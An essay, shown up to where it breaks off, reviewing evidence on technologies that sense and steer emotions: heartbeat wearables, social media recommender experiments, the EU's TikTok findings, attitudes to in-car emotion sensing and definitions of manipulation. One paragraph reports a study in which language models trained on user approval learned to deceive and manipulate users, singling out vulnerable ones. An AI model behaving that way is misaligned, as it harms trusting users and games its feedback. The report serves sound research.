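Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues tested Doppel, a wristband that imitates a heartbeat, in *The calming effect of a new wearable device* (2017). People wore it while preparing to give a speech, believing it was measuring their blood pressure. Those who felt a slow pulse reported less anxiety than those whose wristband was switched off, and their skin conductance responses rose less. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, a systematic review, explains that the pulse was 20% slower than the wearer's initial heart rate. The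 device therefore didn't need to follow the heart during the stressful part, and the experiment can't show whether a pulse unrelated to the wearer's heart would have worked as well.

A false pulse can also make people more anxious. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Heart Rate and Anxiety Level* that a fast heartbeat, presented through vibration and sound, raised both anxiety and heart rate. But a slower heartbeat isn't always more calming. The systematic review describes an experiment in which people who feared heights heard heartbeats as they walked towards the edge of a flat roof, 20 metres up. Speed alone made little difference, but a slow, loud heartbeat caused more anxiety than a slow, quiet one or a fast, loud one.

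### Does the sensing add anything?

A closed-loop system can improve people's moods even if its sensor is useless, because the music or vibration may help regardless of when it comes on. To find out whether sensing adds anything, a researcher has to deliver the same music or vibration without tying it to the person's feelings.

One way to test whether sensing helps is to compare the system with one that chooses the same actions at random or on a fixed schedule. Another, which Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend, is a yoked control, in which each person in the comparison group hears music generated from somebody else's readings. Both groups then hear the same amount and variety of music, so if they improve equally, sensing has added nothing. None of the music studies described here made either comparison.

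Studies of heartbeat feedback have come closer. In *Controlling the Emotional Heart*, people tried to control their heart rate while looking at pictures, with either real or false feedback about it. They succeeded with both kinds of feedback when the pictures were neutral, but only with real feedback when the pictures were unpleasant. This is good evidence that accurate sensing can help, although the participants were deliberately trying to control their heart rate, unlike a driver whose cabin changes colour.

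Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-synchronized Haptic Feedback*, compared vibrations that matched the wearer's real heartbeat with sham vibrations and with none. Thirty people rated their valence and arousal before and after watching frightening and amusing film clips, and the researchers measured how far each person's ratings moved on the valence-arousal map. Real feedback seemed to reduce the disturbance from frightening clips, especially in people who pay attention to their bodies, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

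The longest trial found no advantage for vibrations linked to the wearer's heart rate. Bartlett, Frings and Chaplin (2024), in *Evaluating Doppel's impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*, gave young adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder vibrating wristbands for eight weeks. In one group, the wristband vibrated at a chosen percentage of the wearer's resting heart rate, often 75% or 80%. In the other, it followed a fixed pattern of at most one beat a minute. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version.

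Anxiety fell and focus improved in both groups. A company that tested only its standard wristband would have seen eight weeks of steady improvement and could easily have credited the heartbeat. Bartlett and colleagues had no group without a wristband, so expectation or the passing of time could explain all of the improvement. Only 32 of the 49 participants finished, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the standard wristband. That version also used a resting heart rate instead of following the heart from moment to moment.

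| Study | What the researchers compared | Did sensing add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | Songs to raise or lower skin temperature | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full system, simpler generators, human playlist | Perhaps slightly; the loop's effect isn't separated from other differences |
| Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues | Happy and sad attempts with the same system | Not tested; the reading didn't tell them apart |
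| Azevedo and colleagues | Slow pulse or wristband off | Not tested |
| *Controlling the Emotional Heart* | Real or false heart-rate feedback | Yes, with unpleasant pictures |
| Kim and colleagues | Real, sham or no heartbeat vibration | No reliable difference |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Pulse linked to resting heart rate, or fixed pattern | No advantage found |

Testing the value of sensing takes more people than testing the action, because sensing can account for only part of the benefit. Music's average effect on anxiety is about 0.30 standard deviations. If a sensor-led playlist had that effect and a random one had half of it, the difference would be 0.15, and a researcher would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A carmaker with thousands of connected cars could run such a trial, with the drivers' consent, by playing random music in some cars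 and sensor-led playlists in the others, and asking all the drivers how they felt.

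## Evidence from recommender systems

Social media companies already run trials with hundreds of thousands of people to test recommenders, the software that decides which posts, videos or songs a person gets next. University researchers have found ways to run smaller trials without the companies' help. Like a car that picks music for an angry driver, a recommender chooses content automatically and can learn from the person's response.

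Recommenders are an imperfect guide to mood-steering AI in cars and homes. They mostly choose posts and videos about a particular subject, such as an election or a friend's holiday, while a car or home system may use something with no subject, such as amber light. Recommender users are looking at a screen and can leave at any moment, while a driver has to stay in the car and watch the road. Most recommenders also don't sense emotion or aim for a particular mood. Companies usually set them to raise engagement, meaning measurable activity such as likes, replies and viewing time, and any effect on mood is a by-product. The experiments are therefore most useful for showing how a system that pursues some other goal can affect people's feelings.

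### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on its front page. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used the experiment to test for emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another.

Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. For two comparison groups, the software hid a similar share of posts at random. It then counted the emotional words in people's own updates.

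When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. People who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 points means about one fewer positive word every five weeks. A researcher would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

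The total amount people wrote changed more, falling by 3.3% when Facebook hid positive posts and by 0.3% when it hid negative ones. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and they found that they are. A company interested only in activity would have had a reason to show more emotional posts, regardless of how they affected people's feelings.

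It is doubtful that the word counts measured feelings at all. An update saying "not happy", for example, contains a positive word. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) used data from four studies to compare young adults' Facebook posts with their reports of how they felt through the day. The number of emotion words neither predicted people's feelings nor followed from them. Simulations with increasing numbers of observations did produce significant links, but in three of six models the links ran in the wrong direction. This is a particular problem for an experiment with hundreds of thousands of participants, because a sample that large can make a meaningless link statistically significant.

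The British Psychological Society describes a similar result for everyday speech, based on 1,579 comparisons between people's words and their reported mood. The text may still be informative, because when human judges rated how emotional the Facebook posts were, their ratings did predict how the writers felt.

People may also have adjusted their tone to suit their friends without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry can't fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts also led people to use more positive words. But someone who notices fewer complaints in their feed might well complain less and share more good news to fit in.

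Other researchers have looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. This is good evidence that emotional expression spreads, since a friend's post can't cause rain, but again, posts may not show what people feel. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) followed a random sample of Twitter users for a week and avoided manipulating content because of ethical concerns.

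Those concerns were mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues had written that Facebook's users gave informed consent by agreeing to its Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. A month after publication, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, responded to the criticism in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

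According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the dispute may have helped persuade Facebook to set up an ethical review process, but some critics think companies mainly learned to stop publishing such experiments. If the critics are right, the best evidence on how recommenders affect mood could be in company files.

### Tweets that hold attention and raise anger

Researchers outside the companies can ask people how they feel instead of counting their words. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The participants rated all of these tweets in random order. At about that time, the algorithm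 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

Tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm made people angrier than the newest tweets did, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also made people more anxious (0.12), sadder (0.09) and happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected people to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter would want users to enjoy themselves and come back. Instead, the algorithm seems to have selected tweets that provoked stronger feelings of several kinds.

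The effect on anger was larger for political tweets, at 0.37 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Over all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of what people said they wanted from political tweets, because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the newest tweets first.

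The participants had to read and rate every tweet, including many they would normally scroll past. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated each tweet as they read it, so the results don't show how they felt an hour later.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that changed people's feeds while they were using them. The experiment had 1,256 American participants and took place before the 2024 presidential election. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or general distrust of other people. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

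After three days without changes, a browser extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day far down the feed for some participants. In a separate experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day near where people were reading. Each experiment had a comparison group with an unaltered feed. In short questions within the feed, people rated how angry, sad, calm or excited they felt, from 0 to 100.

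| Feeling | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5.1 points lower | 5.1 points higher |
| Sad | 3.7 points lower | 4.4 points higher |
| Calm or excited | No effect found | No effect found |

The result is more convincing because removing and adding the same kind of post had opposite effects of similar size. About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that hadn't happened, so expectations are less likely to explain the result than in the experiments with coloured light. This also means a recommender can alter people's feelings without their noticing.

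The effect appears to have been brief. When the extension moved hostile posts down, it put the question where a hostile post would have been. People in the comparison group answered just after reading such a post, so their answers reflected their immediate reaction. The day after the experiment ended, the groups did not differ significantly in the emotions they associated with their past week on social media.

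People's attitudes to the other party shifted by just over two points on a 100-point scale, and the shift was still measurable after the experiment. But Milli and colleagues cite a larger study of Facebook and Instagram in which different ranking had no significant effect on such attitudes over periods of two weeks to three months.

### What a listening log cannot show

None of these experiments involved music, which a car or smart speaker is more likely to choose than a political post. Streaming services keep detailed records of what people play, and Spotify's patented system combines listening history with an emotion estimated from speech. But listening history alone can't show whether recommendations follow people's moods or change them.

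Suppose a listener played 20 sad songs last month and 60 this month, and the service recommended most of the extra 40. The listening log could look the same in each of three cases. The listener may have already been sad and chosen a few sad songs, and the software then supplied more. The recommendations may have come first and made the listener sad. Or the listener may have discovered a singer they like and been cheerful throughout, since many people enjoy sad songs.

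Other entries in the log are just as ambiguous. People skip songs they dislike and songs they have heard too often. A song that plays to the end may have pleased the listener, or the listener may have left the room. On a living-room speaker, the listener may not be the account holder.

A streaming company could adapt Piccardi and colleagues' method by randomly moving sad songs up or down listeners' queues and asking them a short question between tracks. Random assignment is essential because a low mood often lifts no matter what the service plays.

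The company would also need something to compare its recommendations with. Milli and colleagues used the newest tweets, but music has no equally obvious neutral order. A shuffled selection of the listener's saved songs would be a reasonable substitute and would test whether the recommender does better than the listener's own choices.

### When changing the listener pays

A recommender can raise engagement by finding what a person already likes or by changing the person, even if no one at the company intends the change.

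In a hypothetical case, a music service learns from listening time. One listener plays music for 40 minutes an evening when cheerful and 60 minutes when low. Tonight, a cheerful playlist would keep them listening for 40 minutes and a gloomy one for only 35, but the gloomy one would leave them low for the rest of the week.

| Playlist | First evening | Each later evening | Seven evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
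| Cheerful | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 280 minutes |
| Gloomy | 35 minutes | 60 minutes | 395 minutes |

What researchers call a myopic recommender, one that maximises only tonight's listening, would choose the cheerful playlist. One that learns to maximise the week's total would choose the gloomy playlist, which is ahead in total minutes by the second evening. It could do this without sensing emotion or measuring sadness. Its target is minutes of listening, rather than a mood as in the control equation for a closed loop, so a worsening mood would not in itself make it stop.

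*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to catch changes in users' preferences before a company releases a recommender. The method learns how people's preferences respond to recommendations, then predicts how a new recommender would shift them. It compares the result with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers consider acceptable. Designers can define these using the preferences people started with or those they would have developed with random recommendations. Training then penalizes a recommender for moving people too far from the safe shifts. In tests on simulated users, recommenders trained with this penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than those trained without it.

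The method depends on assumptions about how people choose, and researchers can't check its predictions by observing preferences directly. Its benchmarks, people's starting preferences and random recommendations, are also debatable. Someone who comes to love jazz has moved away from their starting preferences and may be glad of it. A month of random music could put a person off music altogether, so random recommendations aren't necessarily neutral.

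Asking for feedback can itself create an incentive to change or mislead people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this won better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

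The experiment shows why an average can be misleading, although it doesn't show how many real people would respond this way, because its users were simulated. An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the largest that Kramer and colleagues found, could mean that everyone changed imperceptibly, or that 2% of people changed by a whole standard deviation and the rest didn't change at all. A carmaker testing a sympathetic voice assistant would need to look separately at drivers who are lonely or depressed, because good average ratings could hide harm to them.

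### Ranking by what people ask for

Milli and colleagues tested a simple alternative to choosing tweets by engagement. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. These tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's own selection did.

This selection was also less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. So what people ask for can still be one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. They had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so their results don't establish how well this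 would work across a whole platform.

A gentler feed may not reduce engagement much. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, although the differences tended to favour the more hostile feed, and a larger study might detect a small loss. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit reduced political polarisation without reducing engagement. The study randomly assigned people to one of five altered feeds or an unaltered one. Of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the result may not apply to people who removed it sooner. The main result also concerns political attitudes, which a feed could improve without improving anyone's mood.

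### The TikTok case

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and the European Commission is now using it to press TikTok to rely less on engagement.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke this law. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically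 false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

RTÉ reports that, according to TikTok, one of the app's existing protections for teenagers is a guided meditation that interrupts the feed to help users aged 13 to 17 wind down if they are on the app after 10pm. This is an open loop triggered by the time of day, and it competes with a recommender that learns from what holds people's attention.

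The Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and on 6 November, on the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk, required by Article 34 of the DSA, and its efforts to reduce it, required by Article 35. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

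The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as viewing time. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Investigators examined TikTok's internal documents and about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because their case was about repetition. Officials kept the testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. The Commission's public summary gives no figure for how much the feed changed anyone's mood.

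TikTok may have better evidence. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential company review, first reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of its users, reportedly to measure the effect on engagement. The control group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. In the two weeks before the death, the teenager had viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73% of which had themes of sadness or personal struggle.

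A single case like this can't show whether the feed caused the death, deepened an existing sadness or responded to it. A control group is the right way to find out how a recommender affects people, but two US senators objected to TikTok's use of one, saying the company had knowingly withheld a safety measure from millions of Americans, including children, to see whether protecting them would hurt its finances. The Facebook experiment had raised the same problem of consent, though its participants had much less at stake.

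If the Commission confirms its findings, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global turnover. TikTok can first examine and contest the evidence, and the Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. In September, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

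## What drivers and residents say they want

When researchers ask people about emotion sensing, the usual answer is unease, though people are more tolerant of sensors that might prevent a crash.

### What the sensing is for

The University of Michigan's *Feeling unheard* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States about emotion recognition in 11 settings, including cars, children's toys, social media and consumer research. Comfort was low in every setting, even health care, where it was highest. People were somewhat more comfortable with software detecting happiness or surprise than other emotions, but a car meant to soothe its driver has to detect anger, stress or sadness.

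The university's results are more mixed than it suggests when it emphasises that marginalised groups were less comfortable. People of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in a few settings such as public spaces and job interviews.

Andrew McStay and colleagues have studied attitudes to emotion sensing in Britain for about a decade. For *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024), they held ten focus groups with 46 people in 2021. A moderator took each group through a story in which technology read emotions in everyday places, and most scenes had a good and a less good outcome. Participants feared manipulation mainly from a social media feed and a toy dinosaur that responds to a child's face and voice, and less from the story's home assistant, music service and hire car, which are much closer to mood-steering systems.

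People may see less danger in a hire car than in a news feed, or the story may have influenced their answers. The social media scene included a fake video of the broadcaster David Attenborough and a conspiracy theory about vaccines, so it was likely to prompt talk of manipulation.

The team then surveyed 2,068 UK adults in the summer of 2022 and found that large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and toys. According to *Emotional AI Survey, UK*, the survey's introduction described technologies "that try to measure and understand emotions", which avoids implying that they succeed. The 38 questions covered ten uses, including transport, and tested both positive and negative views.

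Some drivers accept data collection in their cars for the sake of safety. For *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 car users aged 22 to 34 at a Canadian university, for about 100 minutes each. Eleven gave safety as a reason to accept sensors in the cabin. Fifteen worried that someone would use the data for other purposes, such as inferring their habits or personal characteristics. The interviews covered cabin sensors in general, and the researchers described each sensor's privacy risks beforehand, which may have prompted some of the worry. GreenFleet's *UK drivers among most sceptical about AI in cars* reports a similar result from a Deloitte survey, in which British drivers would trade data for anti-theft tracking and emergency assistance.

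Drivers might not accept anger detection even if a carmaker called it a safety feature. For *In cars (are we really safest of all?)*, McStay and Urquhart (2022) interviewed 13 experts on in-car sensing between March and July 2020. One, Seth Grimes, dismissed detecting anger to prevent road rage as "a solution that is trying to discover a market". Another, Gawain Morrison, expected people to stop buying a brand whose cars took control from them without their agreement.

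People who try emotion-sensing features seem to prefer the practical ones. Braun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *What If Your Car Would Care?*, showed 20 features to 32 drivers in Germany and 33 in China. One feature routed the car around places where other drivers had become frustrated, and another kept the voice assistant quiet when the mood in the car was bad. Drivers liked emotion sensing best when it improved something useful or let the assistant act at the right moment, though the researchers had expected the features to appeal mainly as a source of pleasure. Avoiding a frustrating junction removes a cause of anger, unlike amber light, which comes on after the driver is already angry.

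These drivers were probably more enthusiastic than most. All of them owned premium cars and were between 25 and 50, because the researchers wanted likely early adopters.

### Which signals, and who receives them

Li and colleagues found that people worried more about cameras and microphones than about sensors for seat pressure, air quality or bodily signals. The examples people gave were mostly about being recorded while doing things like singing badly, napping or having a private conversation. Few of these worries depend on a machine inferring an emotion. A car that estimated the driver's mood and immediately deleted the video would ease some of them, if the driver believed the video was deleted.

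Drivers can care more about who receives their data than about what kind of data it is. One participant was happy for an insurer to collect driving data, expecting it to confirm a good record. Others objected to the same kind of collection in cars they didn't own. A former ride-hailing driver accepted a camera in a rented company car but would have been uncomfortable using the car, even for work, if it collected biometric data.

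Carmakers' privacy policies have given people reason to worry. In 2023, the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind Firefox, reviewed the policies of 25 car brands and failed all of them. It found that 84% could share or sell personal data and that 92% gave drivers little or no control over it. A policy only shows what a company reserves the right to do, so the review couldn't establish how much data left the cars or whether any of it described emotions.

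Regulators have since learned more about actual practice. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with General Motors over allegations that the company had collected and sold drivers' location and driving data without adequate consent. The settlement barred GM from giving this data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. *Vehicle Privacy Literacy*, a teaching site, still calls Mozilla's review the most comprehensive published audit of its kind, but notes that the Mozilla Foundation lost advocacy capacity when it reorganised in late 2024.

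GM's patent application describes a mood-sensing cabin that would keep its data in the vehicle, and suppliers often make similar promises. Many of the experts McStay and Urquhart interviewed doubted such promises. Ann Cavoukian, a privacy specialist, wanted emotion data to have the same protection as health information and to be disclosed only if the person actively agrees.

### What people say and what they leave switched on

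Drivers' stated worries poorly predict what they do once they own the car. Dealerfloor reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, surveyed nearly 3,500 Subaru owners about a camera system that watches the driver's eyes, and 87% left it on all or most of the time. The system warns distracted drivers and doesn't estimate emotion, so the figure can't show how many people would accept a car that reads their mood. People who strongly dislike cabin cameras may also have bought a different car, as one participant in Li and colleagues' study did.

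People can leave a sensor on without approving of it. Li and colleagues' participants hesitated to disable sensors because they didn't know what else would stop working, and most didn't know how many microphones their car had. One had bought an easily removable cover for the camera.

Professional drivers often have no choice about driver-facing cameras. A truck driver quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking called the cameras a danger because "I feel stressed and nervous about being watched". If other drivers react this way, a camera meant to detect stress would cause some of the stress it detects, and the car might respond by playing soothing music.

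Most survey answers about emotion sensing are guesses about an unfamiliar technology. Georgia Tech (2025) held workshops to let people try it because, according to the university, most people don't know it exists. Of the 32 German drivers in Braun and colleagues' study, only two had come across emotion detection, one in an art installation and the other in workplace safety. After spending 90 minutes with 20 features, people have a better idea of what they are judging, but they still can't know how they would feel the hundredth time the system changed the music.

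### Wanting to stay angry or sad

People who accept having their emotions sensed may still not want the feeling the designer chose. In *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation* (2008), Tamir, Mitchell and Gross told people they were about to play a computer game and asked what they would like to do first. Those expecting a violent, confrontational game were more interested in angry music and angry memories than those expecting to serve customers in a virtual restaurant. Anger also improved performance in the confrontational game, but not in the restaurant game.

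People sometimes want to feel angry because anger is useful. It is unlikely to help them drive, but a driver on the way to confront a dishonest landlord might not want to arrive calm.

Some people also want to feel more unpleasant emotion in general. Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 2,324 university students in eight countries for *The Secret to Happiness* (2017), and about a tenth wanted to feel more anger or hatred than they did. Students whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted tended to be more satisfied with life, even when the emotions were unpleasant. This is a correlation among students, so it doesn't show that giving people the anger they want would make them happier.

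In *Seeking Pleasure and Seeking Pain* (2009), Riediger, Schmiedek and colleagues used mobile phones to ask 378 people aged 14 to 86 how they felt in everyday life and what they wanted to do about it. People usually wanted to feel better, but sometimes they wanted to hold on to a bad feeling or dampen a good one. Adolescents wanted this most often, so a smart speaker that always tries to cheer people up might go against teenagers' wishes most often.

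Better sensors won't solve this, because a driver's position on the valence-arousal circle doesn't show where the driver wants to be. Suppose someone drives home from a funeral playing the dead friend's favourite record. Their valence is −0.5, and they want it to stay there. The car has a perfect sensor, a target valence of 0.4 and a push strength of *k* = 0.5. Its first push is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.45, almost enough to bring the driver to neutral. A less sensitive system might have left them alone for longer.

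People already use phones, music, games and social media to change how they feel, as Wadley, Smith and colleagues describe in *Digital Emotion Regulation* (2020). Listeners have the advantage of picking the song themselves and being able to switch it off. The music player described by the University of Groningen also keeps them in control by letting them choose the target mood, including melancholy.

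What someone wants in the moment isn't always what they would want on reflection, and an enraged driver may be quite content to stay enraged. Other people on the road have a stake too, but their interest is in how the car moves. That is a reason to aim for steady driving, as in Harman's patent, and to leave the driver free to stay in a bad mood as long as the driving is safe.

### People who did not choose the system

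A car or home system also senses people who never agreed to it. One of Li and colleagues' participants recalled a passenger pointing at the cabin camera and asking, "Are you monitoring me?" The driver hadn't installed the camera and didn't know whether it was recording, but tried to reassure the passenger. Another driver complained that everyone in the car hears the safety alerts and feels entitled to judge.

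Passengers have few good ways to refuse sensing. Four participants had worn face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras, and one had a partner who avoided electric cars full of sensors. Some participants, though, were more comfortable with sensors around strangers, because a recording could settle a dispute. One ride-hailing driver had used an audio recording to answer a complaint from a passenger who had wanted an illegal U-turn.

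Sharing a car creates a conflict between privacy and accuracy. One participant who had just stopped sharing with a roommate felt more exposed because all the data now came from one person. Mixed data had been somewhat harder to link to either of them. But a personal baseline improves emotion recognition most, and a car can only build one by identifying the driver and keeping separate records for each person.

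Earlier research reviewed by Li and colleagues found that visitors to smart homes are often unaware of the sensors, want to know what is being collected, and may hesitate to ask a host to turn anything off. In Li and colleagues' own interviews, a company car driver disliked the thought of an employer learning about lunchtime phone calls and singing. A care worker in a client's home could have both problems, since they are both a visitor and an employee and can't easily object or leave. None of these studies interviewed care workers, so this is an inference from people in partly similar positions.

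Attitudes to sensing children's emotions depend heavily on who is watching. Chinese drivers asked Braun and colleagues for a display of a baby's emotional state in the back seat. One of Li and colleagues' participants, who normally found cabin cameras invasive, didn't mind the one a sister used to watch her baby. The toy dinosaur that worried the British focus groups also reported on a child's feelings, but it built a profile of the child and used it to recommend the manufacturer's other products. Bakir and colleagues also cite interviews in which toy experts worried about tired and stressed parents being manipulated.

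### Dependence and loss of skill

There appears to be no long-term study of whether people who live with a mood-steering car or home come to depend on it or get worse at managing their own feelings. The trial of the conversational agent PAIR lasted 14 days, and the trial of the Doppel wristband lasted eight weeks. Both are long for this research, but such a habit might take years to form.

The closest evidence comes from chatbots. In a randomised trial that Fang, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The findings also may not apply to devices such as lamps, because people can't easily spend hours confiding in them as they can with a chatbot.

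A mood-steering system could either improve or weaken drivers' ability to calm down on their own. Practising slow breathing with a vibrating seat may teach a driver to do it without the seat, but a driver whose car changes the music at the first sign of irritation gets less practice at calming down, and may not notice until they drive a car without the system. Researchers could test this by giving the system to a random half of a large group of drivers for a year, then switching it off and comparing how quickly both halves recover from an annoying drive. They would need to keep measuring for several weeks after the switch-off, because people may just miss a familiar feature for the first few days.

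## Where attunement ends and manipulation begins

A driver's reaction to a car that calms them isn't enough to tell whether the car is manipulative. A driver who wants to stay angry may resent it, but people also resent good advice, which isn't manipulative. People can also enjoy an influence that they would object to if they understood it.

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

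### One drive in four versions

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single action. A van cuts in, the driver gets angry, and the car softens its lights and plays slower music. Suppose that the sensor is right and the music works, although the evidence for both is weak. The action then comes in four versions:

- Requested: the driver has asked the car to do this whenever they get worked up.
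- Announced: the driver hasn't asked, but a message on the dashboard explains what the car is doing.
- Secret, for safety: the car gives no explanation, and its purpose is steadier driving.
- Secret, for sales: the car gives no explanation, and its purpose is to make the driver more receptive to an offer that appears ten minutes later.

None of the philosophers below discusses this case, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions to it.

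### Whether the driver can notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it if they tried.

They point out that people are under many influences but rarely feel manipulated, because they can usually notice an influence and allow for it. A driver who knows why the lights have changed can welcome the help or switch it off, but one who doesn't know may believe they got over the van on their own.

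The requested and announced versions therefore pass, and the sales version fails. The secret safety version is harder to judge. The driver can see the softer light but not its purpose, and some philosophers think a hidden purpose is enough. It is less clear that the car exploits a weakness, because anger leads to bad decisions and the light is meant to reduce it.

Susser and colleagues face the same difficulty with nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented that steer people without removing options. They accept nutrition labels, which help people think. They consider putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. Secretly calming someone is much more like the cafeteria placement than the label, so it probably counts as manipulation on their account, though they allow that manipulation can be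 justified.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that manipulation can be fully open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, knowing that guilt will make her cancel. In another, a marketing expert starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

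Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. That doesn't explain why the marketing expert, who understands both the method and the motive, is still affected.

Klenk also objects that a definition based on secrecy makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Two neighbours could own identical cars, and only the one who hadn't read the manual would count as manipulated. He worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain the companies.

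### Whether calm fits the situation

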